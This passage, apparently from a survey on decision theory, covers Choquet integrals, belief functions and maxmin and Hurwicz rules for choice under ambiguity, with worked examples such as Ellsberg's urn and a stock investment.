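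Authors disagree about who first proved this converse. Marinacci and Montrucchio credit Claude Dellacherie, whose paper dates from around 1970. Wakker (1989), in *Comonotonic Additivity for Choquet Integrals*, wrote out a proof, believing that the literature lacked a general one. In a note added in 2011, Wakker reported that Schmeidler's 1986 paper already contained a general proof, and that Schmeidler was wrong to credit Dellacherie with the general case.

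A stronger axiom that required additivity for more pairs of gambles would fail for some belief functions. Marinacci and Montrucchio present a result of Bassanezi and Greco that shows why. Suppose X is better in state 1 than in state 2, and Y is better in state 2 than in state 1. Let all the mass be on the pair {1, 2}. The worst value of X is in state 2 and the worst value of Y is in state 1, so the value of X + Y is strictly greater than the sum of the values of X and Y. With the payoffs in Wakker's example, the acts have values 13 and 1 under this belief function, and their sum (18, 20) has value 18. Bassanezi and Greco state the result for convex capacities, but the capacity used to prove it is a belief function with one focal set.

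The expectation under a particular belief function can still be additive for some pairs of gambles that aren't comonotonic. On the urn, bets on red and on black are worth 1/3 and 0, and together they are worth 1/3. The bets move in opposite directions between red and black, but no focal set contains both colours, so combining them doesn't hedge against any uncertainty that the evidence leaves open. Asano and Kojima (2013), in *An Axiomatization of Choquet Expected Utility with Cominimum Independence*, use this observation to build an axiom for gambles that share a worst state in every set on a fixed list of sets of states. Given a technical condition on the list, the Choquet integral reduces to a weighted sum of the values in single states and the minima over the listed sets.

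For the urn, the list has one entry, {black, yellow}. The resulting form includes a rule that Asano and Kojima take from Eichberger and Kelsey. This rule gives weight α to treating all three colours as equally likely and weight 1 − α to the cautious valuation used here, so a bet on black is worth α/3. The axiom identifies the sets that can carry mass, but it does not require the masses to be positive, since the theorem allows negative coefficients on the minima.

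### Why the two properties do not give a belief function

A rule that is both superadditive and comonotonically additive is the Choquet integral for a convex capacity, and every convex capacity gives such a rule. Marinacci and Montrucchio attribute the equivalence to Choquet. One direction takes two lines. The bets on A and on B add up to the same gamble as the bets on "A or B" and on "A and B", since both sums pay 2 where A and B both happen and 1 where only one does. The bets on "A or B" and "A and B" are on nested events, so their values add exactly, and superadditivity gives

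v(A or B) + v(A and B) = E(bet on A + bet on B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Conversely, the Choquet integral for a convex capacity is the minimum expected value over the distributions in the core. Such a minimum is always superadditive, because the minimum for a sum of gambles uses one distribution for all of them, while the minimum for each gamble alone can use a different one.

These two properties do not single out belief functions, although they capture the idea that hedges add value and that the values of gambles without a hedge add up. A counterexample is an urn with balls of three colours, about which we know only that no colour makes up more than half of the balls. Any one colour might be absent, so each has lower probability 0. Any two colours together make up at least half. The capacity v is therefore the one from the previous section, with 0 for each colour, 1/2 for each pair and 1 for all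 three.

This capacity is convex. For two different pairs, the union has v = 1 and the shared colour has v = 0, so both sides of the inequality equal 1. For a pair and the remaining colour, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2. For two single colours, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 0. The remaining cases are nested events, which always give equality. The Choquet integral for v therefore values a sum of gambles at least as highly as the total of their separate values, so hedging can add value, and the two are equal when the gambles are comonotonic. The cautious expectation for a belief function has the same properties.

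Yet the mass on the set of all three colours would have to be

1 − (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) + (0 + 0 + 0) = −1/2.

If the value of 1/2 for each pair came from evidence pointing to that pair and to nothing narrower, the three separate pieces of evidence would have a total weight of 3/2. No randomly chosen code or partly reliable witness can produce that total. The knowledge about the urn is clear and useful, but it is a bound on proportions, which the kind of evidence a mass function describes cannot generate.

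Three is the smallest number of states for which a convex capacity can fail to be a belief function. With two states, convexity requires v(1) + v(2) ≤ 1, so the remaining mass 1 − v(1) − v(2) is never negative, and every convex capacity is a belief function.

### Inclusion–exclusion for gambles

Halpern and Pucella found the missing property. Let max(X, Y) be the gamble that pays the higher of X and Y in each state, and min(X, Y) the gamble that pays the lower. For two gambles the property is

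E(max(X, Y)) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) − E(min(X, Y)),

and for three it is

E(max(X, Y, Z)) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) + E(Z) − E(min(X, Y)) − E(min(X, Z)) − E(min(Y, Z)) + E(min(X, Y, Z)).

The pattern continues for any number of gambles. It is the inequality that defines complete monotonicity, with gambles in place of events, maxima in place of "or" and minima in place of "and".

Belief functions satisfy this inequality because it holds for each focal set, and multiplying by the masses and adding preserves it when no mass is negative. For a focal set A, let a and b be the worst values of X and Y in A. The worst value of min(X, Y) in A is min(a, b). The worst value of max(X, Y) in A is at least max(a, b), which equals a + b − min(a, b). It may be higher, since someone who can choose between X and Y after seeing the state does at least as well as someone who has to choose beforehand. The longer versions of the inequality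 follow in the same way, because the longer versions of the identity for max(a, b) are also exact for numbers.

Halpern and Pucella prove it from the Choquet sum instead. The event "max(X, Y) > t" is the union of "X > t" and "Y > t", and the event "min(X, Y) > t" is their intersection. Complete monotonicity of Bel therefore gives the inequality at each level t, and adding up the strips of the Choquet sum gives the inequality for the gambles.

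Their main theorem is the converse. If E is positively affinely homogeneous, monotone and comonotonically additive, and satisfies inclusion–exclusion for every number of gambles, then E is the expectation of exactly one belief function. The proof again defines Bel(A) as the value of a bet on A. The maximum of several bets is a bet on the union of their events, and the minimum is a bet on the intersection. For bets, inclusion–exclusion therefore means that Bel is completely monotone, which makes it a belief function. The proof then cuts a gamble X into nested layers, as in Schmeidler's theorem, to show that E(X) is the Choquet sum for Bel.

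Superadditivity follows from the assumptions rather than being one of them, because the Choquet sum for a belief function is a lower expectation over the core. The theorem also implies that the values of bets on events determine the values of all other gambles, which is not true of credal sets in general.

On the urn where no colour exceeds half, the axiom fails for the three bets on pairs of colours. The maximum of these bets always pays 1, so the left side is 1. Each bet is worth 1/2, the minimum of any two is a bet on one colour, worth 0, and the minimum of all three never pays, so the right side is 3/2. The shortfall of 1/2 is the size of the negative mass because, for a set A with at least two states, the mass on A is the left side minus the right side of the inequality for the events obtained by removing one state at a time from A. Marinacci and Montrucchio use this fact to prove that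 non-negative masses and complete monotonicity are equivalent.

The axioms can also be arranged differently, with superadditivity as an assumption and comonotonic additivity as a consequence. Cut a gamble X at a level t into a capped part min(X, t) and the excess above t. The gamble max(X, t) pays t plus the excess, so inclusion–exclusion for X and the constant t gives

t + E(excess) ≥ E(X) + t − E(min(X, t)).

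The values of the two parts therefore add up to at least E(X). By superadditivity they add up to at most E(X), so their sum equals E(X). Cutting X at every payoff level gives the Choquet sum. Someone who starts with a credal set can thus test for a belief function by checking inclusion–exclusion alone.

In *Reasoning about Expectation*, the online text of a 2002 conference paper, Halpern and Pucella (2014) assumed additivity only for positive multiples of bets on nested events. They said they did not know whether a version for arbitrary gambles existed. Comonotonic additivity is that version, and it made the later characterisation simpler to state. The older axiom is weaker but still sufficient, because the proof needs additivity only for these nested bets.

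They prove a similar theorem for *possibility measures*, which are the plausibilities obtained when the focal sets are nested. With masses of 0.4 on {1}, 0.2 on {1, 2} and 0.4 on {1, 2, 3}, the plausibilities of the three states are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the plausibility of any event is the highest among its states. The theorem characterises the corresponding upper expectation by replacing inclusion–exclusion with the requirement that a bet on "A or B" is worth as much as the better of the bets on A and on B.

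A cautious decision-maker could accept superadditivity and comonotonic additivity, which concern hedging, without having heard of mass functions. Inclusion–exclusion for two gambles adds nothing to them, since every convex capacity satisfies it. The version for three gambles is harder to defend as a rule of sensible choice. A person who violates it on the urn where no colour exceeds half is using all the available information and making no obvious mistake. The axiom is better read as a condition on the evidence, which holds when the evidence could have come from random messages with imprecise meanings.

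### An ordinary expectation over sets of states

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, restore additivity by enlarging the space. They treat every non-empty set of states as a single point of a new space, so three states give seven points. Each point's weight is the mass of its set. A gamble X on the states becomes a gamble on the new points that pays, at each point A, the lowest value of X in A. The Choquet integral of X equals the ordinary weighted sum of these payoffs.

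For a belief function, the weights are a probability distribution on the new space, so the cautious decision-maker maximises expected utility there. On Ellsberg's urn, the distribution gives 1/3 to the point {red} and 2/3 to the point {black, yellow}. The bet on black pays 1 at the point {black} and 0 at every other point, so its expected value is 0.

All the caution and the failure of additivity now come from the translation of gambles. The worst value of X + Y in a set is at least the sum of the worst values of X and Y. Marinacci and Montrucchio note that the two are equal for every set exactly when X and Y are comonotonic. The representation fits the reading of Bel as strength of evidence, since the new points are the possible meanings of a message and their probabilities are known. But it doesn't justify considering only the worst state compatible with each meaning, because that choice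 is already built into the payoffs.

If a capacity is not a belief function, some of its weights are negative. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the Choquet integral for any capacity is a difference between two minima, each over a set of additive measures. In the three-colour example, the first minimum comes from the positive weights on the pairs and the second from the negative weight on the whole. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2, whereas those for a belief function always add up to 1.

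### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the Choquet sum becomes an integral over payoff levels, and a belief function need not come from masses on individual sets. Marinacci and Montrucchio give an example, due to Yakar Kannai, in which the states are the positive whole numbers. An event has value 1 if it leaves out only finitely many numbers, and 0 otherwise. This describes someone who is sure that the number exceeds any given bound. The capacity is completely monotone, but the mass cannot be assigned to any set, because removing any one number from a set of value 1 leaves another set of value 1, so no number belongs to all such sets.

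The core of this capacity is not empty, but its members are only finitely additive, because they give each single number probability 0 and the whole space probability 1, which a countably additive probability cannot do. The Choquet integral is still defined. For a bounded gamble it is the limit inferior, the highest level such that the gamble falls below any lower level only finitely often.

Gilboa and Schmeidler later extended the representation over sets of states to infinite spaces and gave conditions under which the measure on those sets is countably additive. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda extended the inclusion–exclusion approach in *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008). They call a rule for valuing gambles n-monotone if it satisfies inclusion–exclusion for up to n gambles at a time. A capacity is *exact* if each event's value is its lowest probability over the core. They show that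 the Choquet integral for an exact capacity defined on all events is n-monotone if and only if the capacity is. Convex capacities are the 2-monotone ones, and belief functions are those that are n-monotone for every n.

They also show that an n-monotone exact capacity defined on only some events has a most cautious extension to all events, and that this extension is also n-monotone. The case of the investor who knew the probability of high Asian sales but had no figures for Europe is a finite example. The known probabilities are additive on the events that concern Asia alone, and their most cautious extension to all events over the four sales outcomes is the belief function computed from the partition into high and low Asian sales.

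## The case for choosing by the worst case

The axioms in the previous section apply to a rule that already assigns a number to every gamble, and they give no reason to choose the act with the highest lower expectation. The economists who defend that choice, above all David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa, start from preferences between acts and ask which patterns of preference a reasonable person could stand by.

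### Confidence in a probability

Schmeidler began with two coins, one that has landed heads about half the time in many tosses and one that nobody has ever tossed. Symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 for heads on either coin, so expected utility gives a bet on each the same value. But the evidence behind the two judgements is very different. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) hold in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* that a perfectly rational person can have more confidence in the first judgement, and can prefer to bet on the tested coin for that reason.

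Savage's *sure-thing principle* excludes such preferences. If two acts have the same consequences on some event, replacing those consequences with other shared ones must not reverse the ranking of the acts. Suppose a person facing Ellsberg's urn prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets now pay on yellow, so this person violates the principle. Ranking bets by their lower expectations produces this pattern, because red has 1/3 and black has 0, while black-or-yellow has 2/3 and red-or-yellow has 1/3.

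Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give an example that counts against simply settling on a probability for black. John, a 70-year-old smoker, looks up his risk of developing heart disease within ten years, and five online calculators give figures from 25% to 53%. Savage's axioms imply that John should act on some probability, but they don't determine which one. If he picks 25% for no particular reason and turns down an insurance policy because of it, an important decision depends on an arbitrary number. Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational for John to admit that he doesn't know where in the range the probability lies.

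This is a good argument for keeping a set of probabilities, but it does not by itself justify judging every act by the least favourable member of the set. Defenders of that rule rely on axioms about mixing and hedging.

### Independence and ambiguity aversion

The standard setting comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. In each state an act gives a lottery with known odds, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, and the decision-maker values these lotteries by expected utility. Acts can then be mixed. The equal mixture of two acts f and g gives, in every state, a half chance of what f gives there and a half chance of what g gives, so its utility in that state is the average of theirs.

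Anscombe and Aumann's *independence* axiom requires that if an act f is better than an act g, then a mixture of f with any third act h is better than the same mixture of g with h. The axiom implies expected utility with a single probability distribution if preferences also rank all acts and are transitive and continuous, and if an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

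Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) keeps the standard conditions but requires independence only when f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic, so that none of them hedges another. A person who meets these conditions ranks acts by the Choquet integral of a utility function with respect to a capacity v. Caution comes from a separate axiom, *ambiguity aversion*, which requires that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is no worse than either. Without this axiom, v can be any capacity. In the example of the bets on black and on yellow, each bet is worth 0, but their equal mixture is worth 1/3.

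Ambiguity aversion makes v convex. Suppose X is worth 5 and Y is worth 3. Then Y plus a sure 2 is also worth 5, so by the axiom the equal mixture of X and Y + 2 is worth at least 5. That mixture is half of X + Y + 2, so X + Y + 2 is worth at least 10, and X + Y is worth at least 8, the sum of the separate values. The same steps work for any two gambles, so the valuation is superadditive, and a superadditive Choquet integral has a convex capacity.

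A single axiom, which Wakker calls pessimism-independence, can serve both purposes. It requires that if f is at least as good as g, and h is comonotonic with g, then the mixture of f with h is at least as good as the mixture of g with h. Since f can be any act, h may hedge f and improve its mixture, but h cannot hedge g.

Theorems of this kind translate the capacity into conditions on choices, which people can then test or dispute. Wakker (1990), in *A Behavioral Foundation for Fuzzy Measures*, says that they neither defend nor criticise the capacity (a "fuzzy measure" in that literature). The proof leaves open whether a reasonable person has to accept ambiguity aversion.

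### A version without lotteries

Schmeidler's axioms require lotteries with known odds, and some critics doubt that such objective probabilities exist. Gilboa's *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities* (1987) avoids objective probabilities by returning to Savage's setting, where acts lead directly to consequences.

Gilboa's central axiom compares improvements. It starts with two equally good acts, one of which pays x on event A and the other x on event B. In both acts, x is then replaced by a better consequence y. If the first act is now at least as good as the second, the improvement on A counts for at least as much as the same improvement on B. The axiom requires that no other comparison of this form give the opposite result, provided that the four acts involving A are pairwise comonotonic and so are the four involving B. Without this condition, the axiom would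 be about as strong as the sure-thing principle. The condition lets an event count for more or less depending on which other events have better or worse consequences. In the urn, for example, yellow adds nothing to a bet on red but adds 2/3 to a bet on black.

The theorem again gives a utility function and a unique capacity, but its technical conditions are more demanding. The person must rank at least three consequences differently, and events must divide so finely that, for any two nested events, the capacity takes every value between theirs. Ellsberg's three states are too few, so the theorem would apply only to a larger space that contains them.

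Gilboa's result provides a foundation for the Choquet integral but not for caution, because his capacity need not be convex. Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion for the special setting with lotteries, but Epstein (1999) notes that many authors who work in Savage's setting have since adopted his definition.

### Independence for constant acts only

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) weaken independence further in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in a journal in 1989. Their *certainty-independence* applies only when the third act h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

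A person's preferences satisfy certainty-independence, ambiguity aversion and the standard conditions if and only if the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some credal set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. The proof turns the preferences into a valuation of gambles. By certainty-independence, scaling the stakes scales the valuation by the same factor, and adding a sure amount raises it by that amount. Ambiguity aversion makes the valuation superadditive, by the argument with 5 and 3 above. The credal set then follows from the theorem on superadditive rules in the previous section.

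For a convex capacity the two theories coincide, and the credal set is the core. Each also covers cases that the other excludes.

| Independence holds for mixtures with | Ambiguity aversion | Acts are ranked by |
|---|---|---|
| any act | follows from independence | expected utility |
| comonotonic acts | not assumed | the Choquet integral for any capacity |
| comonotonic acts | assumed | the lowest expected utility over the core of a convex capacity |
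| constant acts | assumed | the lowest expected utility over any credal set |

An optimist whose capacity is not convex fits Schmeidler's first theorem but not the maxmin theorem. Conversely, a maxmin agent can violate Schmeidler's axiom, as Halpern and Pucella's three distributions show, in which the probabilities 0, 3/8 and 5/8 rotate among three states. A bet on states 2 and 3 has a lower expectation of 0.375, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. If each is mixed equally with a bet on state 3, the sure amount becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.7), worth 0.2, while the bet becomes (0, 0.5, 1), worth 0.3125, and the preference reverses. Schmeidler's axiom forbids this reversal because all the acts are comonotonic. Yet the agent has a good reason for it, since the two bets hedge each other against the choice of distribution even though they don't hedge across states.

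When the evidence takes the form of a belief function, this difference disappears and both theories recommend the lower expectation.

### From preferences to a belief function

Ambiguity aversion yields a convex capacity, which can still have negative masses, as in the urn where no colour makes up more than half of the balls. Takao Asano and Hiroyuki Kojima have tried to rule out negative masses. Their 2015 theorem uses Schmeidler's setting and a fixed list of sets of states. Cominimum independence, the axiom about acts that share a worst state in every listed set, implies that unlisted sets of two or more states have zero mass. Ambiguity aversion makes the masses on listed sets of two or more states non-negative.

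Asano and Kojima (2022), in *Choquet Integrals and Belief Functions*, derive the list instead of assuming it. They consider two states i and j in a set T, and the total mass of all the sets that contain both states and lie inside T. That total equals

v(T) + v(T without i and j) − v(T without i) − v(T without j).

Convexity keeps every such total from being negative, but a total can still include a negative mass if a positive one offsets it. In the urn where no colour exceeds half, if the pair is red and black and T is all three colours, the total is 1 + 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. This is the sum of the mass on the pair, 1/2, and the mass on all three colours, −1/2.

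Their *two-point condition* prevents this. Every set T of two or more states must contain a pair for which the total is non-negative in T and zero in each smaller set that contains the pair. The zero totals make the mass on each of these smaller sets zero, starting with the pair and working upwards. The total in T is then just the mass on T, which therefore cannot be negative. The urn fails the condition because every pair of colours has a mass of 1/2.

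Suppose we replace the payoffs in states i and j with a weighted average of the two, choosing the weight so that the value of the gamble stays the same. Someone with a single probability p can use the weight p(i)/(p(i) + p(j)) on i's payoff in every gamble. For a Choquet integral, the weight may change from gamble to gamble. The total for i and j in T is zero exactly when one weight works for all gambles in which the other states in T pay at least as much as i and j, and the states outside T pay no more than i and j.

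The two-point condition is sufficient for a belief function but not necessary. For example, a mass of 1/3 on each pair of three states gives a belief function, since a random message could name any of the pairs, but the condition fails for the whole space because every pair has positive mass. It is also hard to imagine someone accepting the condition as a principle of sensible choice before working out what it implies about masses.

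### Caution

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) offer a more direct argument for the worst case in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They give the decision-maker two preference relations. A preference is *objectively rational* if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. Objective preferences may leave many acts unranked, but subjective preferences must rank them all because the person eventually has to choose.

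They assume full independence for objective preferences, since anyone who has proved that f is at least as good as g can extend the proof to mixtures. Then f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in a credal set. Two conditions link the relations.

- *Consistency*: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively at least as good too.
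- *Caution*: if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

When subjective preferences also satisfy certainty-independence and the standard conditions, the person must maximise the lowest expected utility over the same credal set. The theorem doesn't assume ambiguity aversion, because caution implies it. A slightly stronger version of caution, *default to certainty*, makes the constant act strictly better in the cases caution covers. With this version, subjective preferences need only be complete, transitive and continuous for the same result to hold.

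Denœux's stock f1 shows why caution and consistency lead to the worst case. Its expected value is between 29.0 and 35.6, depending on the compatible distribution. Under some of these distributions f1 is worth less than a sure 30, so the evidence does not show that f1 is at least as good, and by caution the investor should prefer the sure 30. The same reasoning applies to any sure amount above 29, such as 29.01. But f1 is worth at least 29 under every compatible distribution, so by consistency it is at least as good as a sure 29. The value of f1 must therefore be exactly 29.0.

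Consistency is hard to reject. Gilboa and colleagues themselves describe caution as much more demanding, and caution accounts for nearly all the pessimism. The opposite axiom would require choosing the uncertain act unless the evidence shows that the constant act is at least as good. By the same steps, f1 would then be worth 35.6, its upper expectation. Missing evidence alone favours neither axiom. Someone who adopts caution needs a further reason to put the burden of proof on the uncertain act, such as a duty to justify losses to other people. Such a reason exists in many settings, but it comes from the setting rather than from rationality as such.

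### Total ignorance

Suppose there are 1,000 states and no evidence about any of them. The lower expectation of an act is then its worst payoff. An act that yields 1 in 999 of the states and 0 in the other has a lower expectation of 0, the same as an act that yields 0 in every state.

The axioms permit this tie because they require only that the first act be at least as good as the second. A tie-breaking rule could separate the two, but it wouldn't help much, since the agent would still strictly prefer a sure 0.001 to the act with 999 winning states. The agent also values that act no more highly under total ignorance than after learning that the losing state is certain.

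A defender can reply that the number 999 carries no information. Someone else might describe the same situation with two states, "win" and "lose", and a person who knows nothing has no basis for treating the states in either description as equally likely. That is a fair reason not to value the act at 0.999, but it doesn't show that the value should be 0.

The problem shrinks as the evidence improves. In the contaminated model with equal probabilities and e = 0.1, the same act is worth 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.8991. The worst case dominates only to the extent that mass lies on large sets, so it dominates most under total ignorance.

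### Choosing a narrower set

The other reply is that the credal set in the maxmin theorem need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this set from preferences, and their model doesn't include the evidence. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) include it. Their decision-makers rank pairs of an act and an information set P, which contains the true distribution. Under axioms like those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, the decision-maker evaluates the act by its lowest expected utility over a selected set φ(P).

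Two more axioms imply that φ(P) is a subset of P. Under the first, a decision-maker whose information is a single distribution uses ordinary expected utility. Under the second, if f is at least as good as g under each distribution in P, then f is at least as good as g under P as a whole. Total pessimism, with φ(P) = P, satisfies both axioms, and so does selecting a single distribution from P.

The size of the selected set then measures a person's aversion to imprecision. Person A is more averse to imprecision than person B if A prefers a bet with precise odds to the same bet with imprecise odds whenever B does. Given an axiom that treats mixing acts and splitting states as equivalent, this holds exactly when A's selected set always contains B's. The comparison doesn't depend on how either person feels about ordinary risk.

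Wang's earlier axiom on preference for information forces the decision-maker to use all of P. It requires people to like a smaller information set at least as much as any larger one that contains it, whatever the act. Gajdos and colleagues object that people would then have to welcome the news that the worst state is certain. Their own axiom applies only when the additional information concerns how separate parts of the problem are related. For example, suppose states 1 and 2 together have probability 1/2, and so do states 3 and 4. A bet on "2 or 3" then has a lower probability of 0. If the person also learns that states 1 and 3 are equally likely, the bet has a probability of exactly 1/2. Given some further axioms, a person who never prefers to lack such information must be ambiguity averse, but need not use all of P.

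With additional axioms of invariance, the selected set becomes P shrunk towards its centre. An act's value is then

ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of P),

where ε runs from 0, for expected utility, to 1, for the full worst case. The centre is a geometric average called the Steiner point, and for a belief function it divides each focal set's mass equally among its states. Under total ignorance it is the uniform distribution, so the shrunken set is the contaminated model with e = ε, and the act with 999 winning states is again worth 0.8991 when ε = 0.1.

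In the stock example, the choice between f1 and f4 depends on ε. The centre gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the expected value is 31.8 for f1 and 33.4 for f4. Their lower expectations are 29.0 and 22.3. f1 is therefore the better choice when ε is above about 0.19, and f4 when it is below.

If the value of ε is a matter of taste, it needs no more justification than a dislike of risk, but then the rule no longer follows from the evidence plus a principle. The argument from caution is also lost. With ε = 0.5, f1 is worth 30.4, so the investor prefers it to a sure 30 although the evidence doesn't show that it is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues accept that, without caution, the subjective set can be any closed convex part of the objective one, down to a single distribution. They also suggest that the objective set may be narrower than it looks, since what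 counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of judgement, like the significance level in a statistical test. That is reasonable for John's heart disease, where some calculators may rest on better data than others, but it doesn't help under total ignorance, because no evidence distinguishes the distributions to keep from those to discard.

Shrinking towards the centre also brings back the arbitrariness that sets of probabilities were supposed to avoid. If we merge the 999 winning states into one, leaving two states, the centre gives winning a probability of 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the value of the act then falls from 0.8991 to 0.45 without any new information.

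## Weighing best against worst, or leaving options unranked

The worst-case rule compares actions only by their lower expectations. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives an example with two actions whose expected utilities lie in the intervals [4.8, 6.0] and [4.7, 950]. The rule picks the first action because its lower bound is higher by 0.1, although the second action's expected utility could be as high as 950.

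Someone who finds this choice absurd can accept the same evidence but also give the upper bound some weight. On this view, the masses describe the evidence, and a person's attitude to the remaining ignorance is separate, much like a taste for risk, so pessimism is one of many permissible attitudes. The French decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray formulated axioms for this view.

### Jaffray's theorem

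Jaffray (1989), in *Linear utility theory for belief functions*, works with mass functions over consequences. Every act has one, its evidential lottery. A coin toss that decides between two such mass functions gives each set the average of its two masses, and the result is again a mass function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries can therefore apply to mass functions unchanged:

- The person ranks all mass functions, and the ranking is transitive.
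- *Continuity*: if the first of three mass functions is better than the second and the second better than the third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and another is worse.
- *Independence*: mixing two mass functions with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when the value of a mass function m is the sum of m(A) × U(A) over all sets A of consequences, where U(A) is the value of knowing only that the consequence will be in A. Value is linear in mass because every mass function is a mixture of mass functions that each put all their mass on one set.

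Independence led to a single probability distribution in Anscombe and Aumann's setting, but it doesn't in Jaffray's because the coin toss comes at a different point. In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, the ball's colour is determined before the lottery, so an equal mixture of bets on black and yellow works as a hedge. In Jaffray's mixtures, the coin is tossed first, and the person then holds one bet or the other. Both bets have the same masses on consequences, so their mixture has those masses too and doesn't work as a hedge.

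The linear formula still needs a value for every set of consequences, or 1,023 values for ten consequences. Jaffray's *dominance* axiom reduces this number. It requires a set A to be at least as good as a set B whenever A's worst consequence is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best.

Suppose there are three states and no evidence about them. An act that pays ($0, $50, $100) does at least as well in every state as ($0, $0, $100), and no better in any state than ($0, $100, $100). The second and third acts both have all their mass on {$0, $100}, so by dominance {$0, $50, $100} must be worth the same as {$0, $100}. Ten consequences now require at most 55 values, one for each combination of worst and best. Dominance also rules out averaging all the consequences in a set, which is what dividing its mass equally among them would do.

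The last step introduces the *local pessimism index*, α. Offer the person a choice between two prospects. The first yields something between a worse consequence c and a better consequence d, with no further information. The second yields c with probability α and d with probability 1 − α. The index for c and d is the α that makes the person indifferent. The value of an act is then the sum, over focal sets, of

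m(A) × [α × utility of the worst consequence in A + (1 − α) × utility of the best].

The masses in this formula describe the evidence, the utilities reflect the person's attitude to risk, and α reflects their attitude to ambiguity. α can vary with the pair of consequences, so a person may be more pessimistic about losing a house than about losing a small bet.

### The Hurwicz rule

If α is the same for every pair, the value of an act becomes

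α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation.

This extends a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed for choice without any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to a discussion paper of February 1951 and says that the chooser sets the weight. An index of 1 gives the worst-case rule, and with an index of 0 only the best cases count. With the intervals [4.8, 6.0] and [4.7, 950], the Hurwicz rule picks the second action at every index below about 0.9999.

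In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black is worth (2/3)(1 − α) and a bet on red is worth 1/3, so red is better whenever α is above 1/2. Black-or-yellow is better than red-or-yellow above the same threshold. The choices Ellsberg reported therefore require only mild pessimism, and are not evidence that people consider only the worst case.

For Denœux's four stocks the values are:

- f1: 35.6 − 6.6α
- f2: 54.8 − 24.6α
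- f3: 49.7 − 46.9α
- f4: 49.3 − 27.0α

Stock f2 has the highest value at every index. Stocks f1 and f4 have equal values when 13.7 = 20.4α, at an index of about 0.67, and f1 is better above that point. If f2 were not for sale, the investor would buy f1 at indices above 0.67, f4 between 0.02 and 0.67, and f3 below 0.02.

The evidence makes f2 the best choice for both optimists and pessimists. With no evidence about the three scenarios, the choice would depend much more on the index. The rule would select f3 for an index below about 0.49, f4 from there to 0.975, and f1 above that, but never f2.

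The Hurwicz rule does not solve the problem of the 1,000 states about which nothing is known. An act that pays 1 in 999 of them and an act that pays 1 in only one of them are both worth 1 − α. Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, discuss a three-state version and call such a tie the price of complete objectivity. They point out that their approach never strictly prefers a dominated act, and that Bayesians also allow such ties when the acts differ only on an event of probability 0. This comparison is not very reassuring, because the 998 states on which these two acts differ might be almost certain to include the true state.

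Any index below 1 can also violate ambiguity aversion. Suppose that α = 0.7 and there is no evidence about which of three states holds. Bets on state 1 and on state 2 are each worth 0.3. An equal colour-first mixture of them pays 1/2 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3, so it is worth only 0.15, because mixing lowers the best payoff without raising the worst. Anyone who insists on ambiguity aversion in every such case must set α to 1, but there is no reason to adopt the axiom in general if one accepts the mixture's lower value.

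### Other routes to the same formula

Jaffray and Wakker start one step earlier than Jaffray, with the source of the masses. A shopkeeper is deciding whether to serve a last customer or leave for a concert. Among customers, 60% own a low-price television, 30% a medium-price one and 10% a high-price one, and people always buy in the same price range as the television they own or the next one up. The sale therefore has mass 0.6 on {low, medium}, 0.3 on {medium, high} and 0.1 on {high}. Suppose the profits from low-, medium- and high-price sales have utilities 0, 5 and 10, and the concert has utility 4. Serving the customer has a lower expectation of 2.5 and an upper expectation of 7, so a shopkeeper with a constant index serves if the index is below 2/3.

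Like Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, they treat acts with the same masses on consequences as equally good, and they restrict Savage's sure-thing principle to *unambiguous* events. An event is unambiguous if no focal set lies partly inside it and partly outside, as with red in the urn. The Ellsberg choices don't violate this weaker principle, because they involve acts that differ on "red or black", an ambiguous event. Given continuity, the weaker principle holds exactly when value is linear in mass. If a monotonicity condition is added, value depends only on the best and worst consequences in each focal set. The full sure-thing principle can hold in this framework only if the person is indifferent between all consequences.

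In Ghirardato (2001), *Coping with ignorance*, the imprecision comes from the decision-maker's description of the problem. The decision-maker knows that the list of states is too coarse, perhaps because of unforeseen contingencies, so an act leads from each state to a set of consequences. If a state has probability 0.3, the set that the act assigns to it gets a mass of 0.3. Ghirardato derives a formula like Jaffray's from axioms close to Savage's and an assumption about how the decision-maker copes with the coarse description. Ghirardato argues that if the description becomes finer and stays faithful to reality, the decision-maker comes to resemble Savage's.

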